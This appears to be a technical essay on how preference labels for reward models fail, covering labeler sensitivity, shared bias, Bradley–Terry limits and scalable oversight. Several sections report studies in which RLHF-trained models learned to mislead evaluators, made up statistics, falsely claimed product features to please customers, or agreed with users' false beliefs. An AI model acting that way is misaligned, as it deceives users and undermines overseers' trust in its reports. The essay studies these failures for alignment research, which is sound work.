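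If labelers consistently overrate some feature, such as length, their labels on new pairs will contain the same error. The reward model learns a positive weight for length, and more data makes the estimate of that weight more precise. A developer who knows that length shouldn't matter can include it as a separate feature, collect labels on pairs in which length and quality vary independently, and ignore the length weight when scoring responses. Comparing responses of equal length also works. But developers can't tell from the labels alone which features labelers overrate, so they need another source of information.

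In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, labelers were right only a third of the time on average, and Crowd-BT ordered 11% of item pairs correctly. Because it treated most labelers as reliable, its ranking came out reversed. More labels could not have shown which ranking was right, because reversing every score and replacing every reliability η with 1 − η leaves the probability of the labels unchanged. When Crowd-BT instead started from each labeler's accuracy on five pairs with known answers, it ordered 90% of item pairs correctly.

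Active selection can make shared error more damaging. Suppose a correct but dull answer is better than a confident wrong one by 2, and the shared error b is −2. Labelers split evenly over such pairs, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to predict that the two answers are equally likely to be preferred. Entropy and D-optimal rules then rate these pairs as highly informative and may use many labels on them, which trains the reward model to score confident wrong answers as highly as correct but dull ones.

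Labelers who share an error can agree more because of it, so their agreement does not reveal the error. A developer has to compare the labels with answers that someone has checked in another way. Asking one model the same question many times is an especially weak check, because the model has the same blind spots each time.

### Difficult training pairs

Two studies removed difficult pairs from existing datasets and trained better language models on the rest. They defined difficulty differently, and neither fully separates mislabeled pairs from pairs that are too hard for the model being trained.

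Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and kept the pairs with the widest gaps in predicted reward. They trained a new reward model on those pairs and used it to train a language model. GPT-4 compared the language model's responses with the ones people had preferred in the original data. The table gives the win rate for the best subset size under each method.

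| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Widest predicted gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

To check the labels, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 matched the original label less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the narrowest predicted gaps, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the widest. Reward models trained on the pairs with the narrowest gaps scored below 50% on the test set.

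Random labels would give 50%, so they can't alone explain why these models fell below it. The cause may be that Lin and colleagues measured the gaps with a reward model that had already trained on the same labels. If a label contradicts what the model learned from other pairs, training on it shrinks a large predicted gap towards zero. Pairs with small predicted gaps would then include many of these contradictory labels, and a model trained only on those pairs would learn to follow them.

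The filter also had little effect on how often the reward model scored the preferred response higher. It mainly widened the gaps between scores. This has the same effect as weakening the drift penalty, so the language models may have improved partly because they moved further from their starting points. Tuning the penalty separately for each reward model would test this.

Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument for dropping close pairs assumes that every recorded choice favours the better response. If labels on close pairs sometimes favour the worse response, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the training loss is still correct on average, so these pairs add noise without biasing the reward model. Performance also fell when Lin and colleagues kept less than about half the data, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

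Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured each pair's difficulty by how badly a model trained with DPO on the other half of the data predicted its label. Training on the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs worked better than training on all of them for four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised Mistral 7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9%, and Llama 3 8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. The filter tends to favour longer responses, but most of the gain remained after correcting for length.

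Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs were mostly beyond the models' capacity, not mislabeled. Their evidence is that reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in one dataset did not improve the model. This rules out most of those labels being backwards, but the labels could still have been close to random, because reversing random labels leaves them random.

Their experiment with model size is better evidence. Using the same dataset, they trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of the pairs, adding them from easiest to hardest. The best share rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Wrong labels alone would not obviously explain why the larger model benefited from pairs that harmed the smaller one, although larger models might also be less affected by wrong labels.

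A correct label can do harm when the model can't detect the reason for it. Suppose a labeler correctly prefers a short valid proof to a long one with a subtle mistake. A model that can't detect the mistake can still detect the difference in length, so it may learn to favour short proofs. Better labelers would not help, because the label is already correct, but a larger model might. If the labeler had wrongly preferred the flawed proof, a larger model would only learn the labeler's error better.

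A developer can tell these harms apart by giving experts as much time as they need to relabel a sample of difficult pairs. If training on the new labels removes the damage, the old labels caused it. If the new labels mostly match the old ones and the damage remains, the pairs are probably too hard for the model, and the developer can save them for a more capable one.

A developer can't use Gao and colleagues' filter to choose pairs for labeling, because it needs the label to measure difficulty. Lin and colleagues' filter could be applied before labeling, using a reward model trained on earlier labels, but the filter would also discard the evenly matched pairs that are most useful for learning trade-offs.

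## When the labeler cannot see the difference

Random mistakes make preference labels less informative, but a developer can make up for them by collecting more labels, as long as labelers respond to the true reward gap. They may stop doing so as models improve. A labeler with ten minutes may be unable to tell a sound argument from one with a subtle flaw, or may find the flawed one more convincing.

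### Two reasons for an even split

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls close pairs "hard because close" and pairs with a hidden difference "hard because hidden". Both kinds can produce an even split, and Xing describes both with one formula for the log-odds of choosing the first response:

log(q/(1 − q)) = η + βΔ.

Here q is the probability of that choice, Δ is the reward gap, and β is the labeler's sensitivity, as before. The new term, η, is the labeler's bias towards one response for reasons other than the reward gap, such as its format or its position on the screen.

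The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people stop gathering information when more of it isn't worth the effort. In that theory β is one divided by the cost of information, so it depends on the pair as well as the person. The same labeler might have a β of 1 for two recipes and 0.05 for two long proofs.

Planting errors in answers gives some idea of how often labelers miss a real difference. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers took pairs of long factual answers from one model and put one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one answer of each pair. On average, three labelers called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the answer without the planted errors in 77% of the rest, so they chose the worse answer for about 19% of all pairs. A wrong date is easy to check once someone suspects it,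 unlike a flaw in a long chain of reasoning.

### What low sensitivity costs

If the labeler has no lean toward either response, the probability of preferring the first is q = σ(βΔ), where Δ is the quality gap and β is the labeler's sensitivity to it. This probability rises with the gap at a rate of βq(1 − q). Squaring that rate and dividing by the label's variance, q(1 − q), gives the Fisher information about the gap, β²q(1 − q), as in adaptive testing. It is highest for an evenly matched pair, where it equals β²/4, so such a pair gives only 1% as much information at β = 0.1 as at β = 1.

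Xing also works out a minimum number of labels. Suppose a developer knows that the gap is either Δ or −Δ and wants to find out which, with at most a probability α of being wrong. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two possible distributions of a label is βΔ tanh(βΔ/2), which is at most β²Δ²/2. Over n independent labels the divergence is n times as large. Pinsker's inequality limits how reliably any test can distinguish two distributions with a given divergence, and it leads to

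n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²Δ²).

The table uses a gap of 1 and an error probability of 5%. When β is known, the best test is a majority vote, and the last column gives the number of votes it needs.

| Sensitivity β | Labeler picks the better response | Minimum labels by the formula | Labels needed for a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 3.2 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 13 | about 45 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 324 | about 1,080 |
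| 0.05 | 51.2% | 1,296 | about 4,330 |

The formula underestimates the number of labels needed by a factor of more than three, but its scaling is right. Dividing sensitivity by ten multiplies the number of labels by a hundred, and when sensitivity is zero (β = 0), no number of labels is enough.

Using every earlier label to choose the next pair does not remove this limit, because another of Xing's bounds applies to any selection rule. Suppose β is 0.1 on every pair and no gap exceeds 1. Under this bound, the developer needs at least 555 labels for an even chance of identifying the right reward function among 1,024 equally likely candidates. A selection rule could reduce that number by choosing pairs on which labelers are more sensitive, but those pairs may not involve the quality that labelers fail to notice.

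### Why labels alone cannot separate the two

These calculations treat β as known. If the developer has to estimate both β and Δ from labels on one pair, the information matrix is

q(1 − q) × [β², βΔ; βΔ, Δ²],

with the semicolon separating its rows. Its determinant is zero, because the labels measure only the product βΔ.

Labels on other pairs don't necessarily help. In this example, labelers compare three responses, and two very different sets of rewards fit their choices exactly.

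| Pair | First response wins | Log-odds | β if the rewards are 0.6, 0.4 and 0 | β if the rewards are 10, 4 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.033 |
| B against C | 60% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A against C | 65% | 0.6 | 1 | 0.06 |

On the first explanation, the three responses are close in value. On the second, A is far better than the others, but labelers hardly notice. Xing proves that if sensitivity can differ between pairs, any rewards that rank each pair as the majority of labelers did can fit the data. If labelers can also be biased toward one response, any rewards can fit, including ones that reverse the ranking. A larger reward model or dataset would not settle which explanation is right. The plain Bradley–Terry model settles it by assuming equal sensitivity on every pair, which determines the rewards up to their overall scale.

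If β, the labeler's sensitivity to the quality gap between two responses, is 0, each label is a coin toss. It has the maximum entropy of 1 bit but gives no information about the gap. If β is 0.1 and the gap is equally likely to be 1 or −1, a label still has 1 bit of entropy but gives only 0.0018 bits of information about which response is better. A rule that selects pairs by predictive entropy would give both pairs the highest score.

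Researchers who know the gaps in advance can measure sensitivity. Xing reanalysed a 2017 experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the gaps exactly. Individual sensitivities ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of 1, the least sensitive person would be right 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%.

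In the same data, a single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about the signed gap but only 0.0001 bits about its size. Response time gave 0.035 bits about the size, since people averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the widest gaps. Xing suggests response times could therefore help separate near-ties from large gaps that labelers failed to resolve. I doubt they would expose a fully hidden difference, because a pair in which the labeler notices no difference should feel like a tie and take about as long.

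Asking labelers to explain their choices may not help either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify each choice. On four trials per person, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, for its "specific and accurate information". A fluent reason is therefore poor evidence that the labeler saw the difference, though the swaps don't show that the original choices, which an ordinary labeling project would record, were wrong.

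### Right majorities, wrong ranking

Uneven sensitivity can spoil a ranking even when most labelers choose correctly on every pair. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The table uses a version with the same number of labels on each of the three pairs.

| Pair | True gap | β | Better response wins | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
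| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0, so it ranks B above A. B scores high because labelers easily see that it is better than C. A is better than C by twice as much, but labelers can barely tell. This could happen if B and C were proofs by the same method, so their differences were easy to spot, while A used a method that was hard to compare with either.

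No set of scores can match these choices. In log-odds, A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2, so A should lead C by 2.4, but it leads by only 0.4. The fit spreads the discrepancy over the three pairs, in amounts that depend on how often labelers judged each pair.

The choice of pairs therefore affects the ranking as well as its precision. If labelers judged A against B one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would put A first. A rule that favours uncertain outcomes would move the fit toward that ranking, because the fitted model gives A a 47% chance of beating B, which is close to even. A rule that favours wide predicted gaps would pick the other two pairs and leave the ranking wrong. Even with unlimited labels, two developers using different selection rules could get different rankings from the same labelers.

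### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

The discrepancy in that example suggests a test for real data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around any loop, such as A to B to C and back to A, must sum to zero. Xing applied this test to 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. After removing ties and keeping pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, the largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing split the log-odds into a part that a set of scores could explain and a cyclic part that no set of scores could.

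The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. Some of this is noise, since chance alone creates small cycles. In 2,000 datasets simulated from the Bradley–Terry model, the cyclic share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them. The votes therefore contain slightly more cycles than a single score per model can explain. Allowing for noise, the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits per vote.

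Xing is cautious about the cause because the votes pool many people and many kinds of prompt, and pooling can create cycles even if each person's sensitivity is the same on every pair. The analysis also depends on which models the website paired. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the result, to a p-value of 0.06 on the same pairs. The excess of cycles was largest for coding prompts, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, which Xing reads as a sign that difficulty in evaluating answers causes cycles. But the coding result was not statistically significant, and there was no excess for mathematics, where checking an answer can be at least as hard.

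A dataset can pass the cycle test and still be badly wrong. If labelers are equally insensitive on every pair, the log-odds all shrink by the same factor and no cycles appear. Cycles also don't appear if every labeler has the same taste for, say, confident answers. Each response's score is then βR + b, where R is its true reward and b is its bonus for sounding confident, and the Bradley–Terry model fits these scores perfectly.

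### False certainty about a hidden feature

The two responses in pair C, from the five-pair pool used earlier, differ by 2 on the second feature and not at all on the first. If the second feature's true weight is 1, the reward gap is 2, and a labeler with a sensitivity of 1 who can see this feature would pick the better response 88% of the time. Labelers who can't see it would split evenly.

The reward model's estimate of the weight then settles near 0. The formula for its standard error assumes a sensitivity of 1, so each label counts as 0.25 × 2² = 1 unit of information, and 100 labels give a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1. But the labels contained no information about the weight, and its true value is ten standard errors away from the estimate.

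| Labelers' sensitivity to the second feature | Expected estimate of its weight | Reported standard error after 100 labels | Correct standard error if β were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Infinite |

The D-optimal rule makes this worse by picking C first and then treating it as settled. After 100 labels, the gain from another label on C has fallen from 1 to about 0.01, so the rule moves on to other pairs.

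Labels on the other pairs would not expose the mistake. The two responses in pair E differ by 1 on each feature, so the true gap is 2, but labelers see only the 1 that comes from the first feature. They choose the better response 73% of the time, which is the rate a reward model with a weight of 0 on the second feature predicts. Held-out labels from the same people would also match the model's predictions.

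A developer who knew that β was 0 for the second feature could put that value into the formula. The gain from C would then be zero, and the rule would never pick C. The uncertainty about the weight would correctly stay at its starting value, but the developer would learn nothing about the weight.

When a language model trains on this false estimate, which gives the second feature a weight of 0, even a tiny gain on the first feature raises the reward, however much the second gets worse. If the first feature is readability and the second is factual accuracy, training can make the prose slightly smoother but less accurate.

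### When differences mislead

A labeler who can't see the difference between two responses has to guess, and one who responds to the wrong cue can be wrong more often than chance. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes models more convincing without making them more correct.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" describes training 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. One version used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences, and another used a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs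 with a few simple tests of their own. Evaluators then judged whether each output was correct, with three minutes for a reading answer and ten for a program. Training barely improved correctness in any setup.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
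| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the second setup, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests after the models were trained than before, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. The trained models made up statistics, gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. One faulty program from a trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained version's faulty program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

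Later work casts doubt on how these models came about. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found from the code that training had cut the stories to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was never given the story. Because the language model usually lacked the information to answer correctly and the reward model could not check its answers, it could only learn to sound convincing. When they reran the Arena version, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

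Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the new model but the stories still cut, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They fixed only this one setup and did not repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, the cuts were less severe, affecting about a third of the prompts, but nobody has shown how much of the effect they explain. Wen's team defended the missing story as realistic because people with little time can't check a long text either.

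People did accept more wrong answers from the models Wen and colleagues trained, but the evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models is now weak. The flawed reading experiment still shows what can happen when a reward model has no access to the truth. However, the language model in that experiment usually didn't have enough information to answer correctly. This is an important difference from a very capable model, which might have that information but no incentive to give the right answer.

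In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to that situation, in which a shopping assistant had information about products but the customer could see only the price. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. When the assistant's information showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same features suggested that it had not simply become confused about the facts. Training rewarded satisfaction before the customer could find out the truth, so these figures show the effect of a particularly poor signal. Customers who had used the product might give very different feedback.

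More effort from the judge doesn't always correct a mistake. In Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), 106 freelancers answered 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. They became more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research, even when it was wrong, and ended up 73–74% accurate. Ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer were also 73% accurate. A labeler comparing two responses doesn't know which one the model would favour, so this bias may be weaker in preference labeling.

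### More precise estimates of a mistaken judgement

Better pair selection helps a reward model learn the weights that predict labelers' choices. If labelers are misled, those weights are wrong, and learning them faster can make the result worse.

Suppose admitting uncertainty makes an answer slightly better (a true weight of 0.2), but labelers dislike it, so their choices imply a weight of −0.3. A random pair gives 0.05 units of information about this weight, and a well-chosen pair gives 0.2. The table shows the chance that the estimated weight has the right sign.

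| Labels | Random pairs: standard error | Random pairs: right sign | Selected pairs: standard error | Selected pairs: right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 25% | 0.22 | 9% |
| 400 | 0.22 | 9% | 0.11 | 0.4% |
| 1,600 | 0.11 | 0.4% | 0.06 | Almost never |

Selection works as intended, reaching the same precision with a quarter of the labels. But the estimate converges on −0.3, which has the wrong sign. Only noise could produce the right sign, and selection removes that noise. Even a perfect design would leave the weight off by 0.5.

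Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the limit of unlimited labels. For prompts in which the user states a false belief, they compare responses that agree with it to responses that correct it. If labelers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction are positive.

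Because log-odds are unbounded, a few obvious mistakes can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer the agreeing response in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth its falsehood is plain enough that 99% reject it. The average log-odds for agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the reward favours correction. If only 95% reject it, the average is +0.07 and the reward favours agreement. A modest loss in labelers' ability to spot the worst errors can therefore change whether the model learns to correct or to agree.

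Shapira and colleagues tested for this by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual prompts and scoring them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Labelers' bias may not be the only cause, because a reward model that can't identify the right answer could also favour the false one.

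Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who writes the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may share the false belief. Meta collected its Llama 2 labels this way, but the conjecture is untested.

Standard accuracy checks may barely detect bad labels. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data after reversing some of the labels. Reversing a random 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on which labels were reversed. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest score margins, the smaller of two reward models changed its preference on 23% of pairs. It changed its preference on 40% when Wu instead reversed the 30% with the narrowest margins. A margin can be narrow because the two responses are similar in quality or because the reward model, like the labelers,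 failed to detect a difference.

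## Restoring information when models outperform labelers

One label adds β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the information about a reward model's weights. A selection rule can pick out pairs in the candidate pool with better values of p and z. But if labelers no longer notice the differences that matter, β is close to zero and each label adds almost no information. The developer then has to put different responses in the pool, find another labeler, or make the judgement easier.

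### Pairing different versions of a model

The easiest change is to draw the two responses from different versions of the model, as Meta did for Llama 2. Suppose the quality of each version's responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5. The squared difference in quality between two responses from the same version then averages 0.5. If the newer version is better by 1 on average, taking one response from each version raises that average to 1.5.

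The increase is all in one direction in feature space, the difference μ between the two versions' average features. Suppose the features of each version's responses have the same covariance Σ, and let z be the difference in features between the two responses in a pair. The average of zzᵀ is 2Σ when both responses come from the same version and 2Σ + μμᵀ when one comes from each. So if the newer version writes more clearly but is no more accurate, the developer learns more about clarity from mixed pairs but nothing extra about accuracy.

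Raising the temperature makes a model choose less likely words more often, which enlarges Σ. This adds information about every direction in which the responses vary, but makes the responses worse.

A wide gap between versions also makes the label less necessary. In the example, the newer version's response is better in 92% of the mixed pairs. A labeler with a sensitivity of 0.1 would pick the better response in only about 52% of them, so the developer would do better to skip the labeler and assume the newer version's response is better.

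### Pairs whose order is known in advance

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with two small models from the same family. They had both models answer each prompt and recorded the larger model's answer as the preferred one, without anyone comparing the answers. They then used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. Before this training, it averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks.

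| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Preferred model's own average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Strong models, ranked by GPT-4o | The same pool of models | – | 63.0 |

The last row shows results for the original Tülu 3 preference data, whose GPT-4o labels alone cost about $10,000. The data in the third row performs as well, even though its answers come from models no better than the one being trained. Training Llama models to imitate weak preferred answers made them worse, so the benefit came from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. About a third of the 6.2-point gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, which tests general answer quality, while scores on coding and on one broad reasoning test hardly changed.

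Model size is a crude guide to quality, and GPT-4o disagreed with it on 19.5% of the pairs. Yet when Geng and colleagues replaced the size-based labels with GPT-4o's, the average score fell slightly, to 62.9. They also built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average difference in quality grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off.

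### Whether easy pairs teach what the best responses need

These gains were in an 8-billion-parameter model that had much room to improve. One of Geng and colleagues' smaller experiments better matches the situation of a developer who already has the strongest model available. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of a related 3-billion-parameter model, and its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it on the reverse preference lowered the average to 63.2, so the direction mattered. But 0.4 points is a small gain from 50,000 pairs, and this model had already been through full post-training.

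Another experiment shows that a model can learn which way to change its answers without learning where to stop. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word was a heading. Headings are harmless, but if weak answers are too short and strong ones longer, the same kind of training could produce answers that are far too long, and the dataset would contain no pair in which such an answer is rejected.

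Training on two of the 21 Qwen datasets also made the model worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from another strong model, with 14 or 32 billion parameters. Training made both answers in each pair less likely, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model being trained was learning to avoid good behaviour.

Their theory covers a simpler case, in which a student and two teachers are all logistic regression models. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a model's weights and the true weights, so that a perfect model has α = 1. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers over the worse one's can help if

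(α_better − α_worse)(1 − α_student²) > α_student × overlap.

The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's error. When there are many weights, errors in random directions hardly overlap, so most pairs of teachers can improve the student, even when both teachers are worse than the student.

The condition gets harder to meet as the student improves. A student that misclassifies a third of all cases has α = 0.5, and one that misclassifies 4.5% has α = 0.99, so the factor 1 − α² falls from 0.75 to 0.02. A better student also has less error that can overlap with the teachers' errors, but after accounting for this, the left side of the condition is still about 12 times smaller relative to the right. In addition, the errors of real language models are unlikely to point in random directions, because the models learn from much of the same text.

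A reward model trained on pairs of strong and weak responses may not learn to compare two strong ones. If the weak model's proofs fail at algebra, the reward model will learn to check algebra. But two strong proofs may differ only in whether a lemma applies, and the training pairs hardly differed in that respect. This fits the result from Melikidze and colleagues, whose pairs ordered by model size produced their best language model and by far their worst reward model. Before relying on constructed pairs, a developer should test the reward model on pairs of strong responses that experts have taken the time to check.

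### Specialists who rule answers out

When a problem spans several fields, there may be no single expert who can identify the right answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) instead ask experts to rule out answers they know are wrong. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the heart is not the cause.

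Their method applies to questions with K options, each in a different specialist's field. The developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the option in that field. A yes gives the correct answer. A no rules out one wrong option, chosen at random from the wrong ones. If the model under test avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of these cases, its accuracy is estimated as

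(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

For example, suppose specialists rule out one of four options on each of 1,000 questions, and the model avoids the ruled-out option on 900. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The 90% avoidance rate is well above its estimated accuracy because a wrong answer also avoids the ruled-out option two times in three.

To match the precision of n ordinary labels on a model with accuracy A, a developer needs n(1 + (K − 2)/A) of the weaker labels, where K is the number of options. At 70% accuracy, that is 3.9 times as many labels for four options and 12.4 times as many for ten. More options also magnify labeling errors. If specialists' errors shift q by one percentage point, the estimated accuracy moves by three points with four options and by nine with ten.

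Yin and colleagues used the estimate to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents improved, so these labels can be used for training as well as testing. Open-ended responses have no fixed list of options, but a specialist could still reject one of two responses for a mistake in their own field. Choosing the right specialist would then matter a great deal, because if the decisive flaw is equally likely to fall in any of ten fields, a specialist picked at random has only a one in ten chance of being able to see it. Liu and colleagues' method of choosing the pair and the labeler together would suit this case, provided someone can tell from the responses which field is relevant.

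### Models as labelers

A developer can also give difficult pairs to a stronger model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* describes a system in which a fast reward model handles most pairs and passes the uncertain ones to a slower, more expensive model that reasons before it judges. This saves money when the reward model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. It would not catch the error described in the previous section, where training on a hundred coin-toss labels produces a reward model with false certainty that a hidden feature has no value. Those pairs would not be passed on, because the reward model's uncertainty about them would be low.

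Models can also be much better at recognising sound work than unsound work. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified every research proposal that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of those they considered unsound. A more aggressive prompt raised its accuracy on unsound proposals to 55.6% but lowered its accuracy on sound ones to 74.4%. The average of the two rates rose from 53% to 65%, so much of the change was a shift from leniency to strictness. Asking the model to compare two proposals cancels any leniency that applies equally to both.

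Comparisons can be difficult for models too. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of 92 pairs, while another human researcher would match it on an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, the standard error is about five points, and almost every other model was within two standard errors of guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

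The 77% is a rough estimate. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew a score from a researcher who had not helped set the label, so different people could score the two proposals in a pair. When they used only pairs in which one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but that left just 50 of the 92 pairs.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, agreeing with the researchers on 69% of them. If those 74 belong to the 92, it agreed with them on only about 4 of the other 18, and random guessing would match that few less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. Preference training mostly uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, so a weakness on those pairs would matter more than the overall score suggests.

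Models look stronger when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (2026) tests judgement about the design of experiments with measurable outcomes, and the best model beat the human experts. Measurable outcomes can also show which judge is right. On *TASTE*, the researchers' opinion is the only standard, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks for it. But better judgement is a poor explanation for a score near 50%, unless the researchers' shared preferences are themselves nearly worthless.

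### Discussion, arguments and debate

For each prompt in *TASTE*, four researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between each researcher and the pair they had not spoken to, so two people simply persuading each other could not raise the figure. Agreement was 53% before discussion. After discussion, it was 68% among the preferences that researchers marked as strongly confident. Sometimes the discussion only revealed that one person had misread a proposal.

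If researchers are equally skilled and err independently, 53% agreement means that each picks the generally favoured proposal about 62% of the time, and 68% agreement means that each does so 80% of the time. Some of that improvement comes from dropping the less confident preferences, which a developer still has to pay for. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised agreement to its final 77%, but excluded the close pairs.

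A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that either people or models could reach a considered opinion with so few resources. But more time does not always help. In the confirmation-bias study described earlier, people did research online and were still no more accurate than GPT-4 itself. Half of them also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims, but Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from it.

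Their first experiment tested a way to counter the bias. They had 192 people answer difficult two-option questions after a conversation with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall.

Those two results are consistent if people also became a little less willing to accept correct answers. When a model is right three times in four, a three-point drop in people's accuracy on its right answers cancels a nine-point gain on its wrong ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. When the model is right 95% of the time, a drop of half a point cancels the same gain. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to reward a wrong answer than to reject a right one, and average accuracy doesn't measure that.

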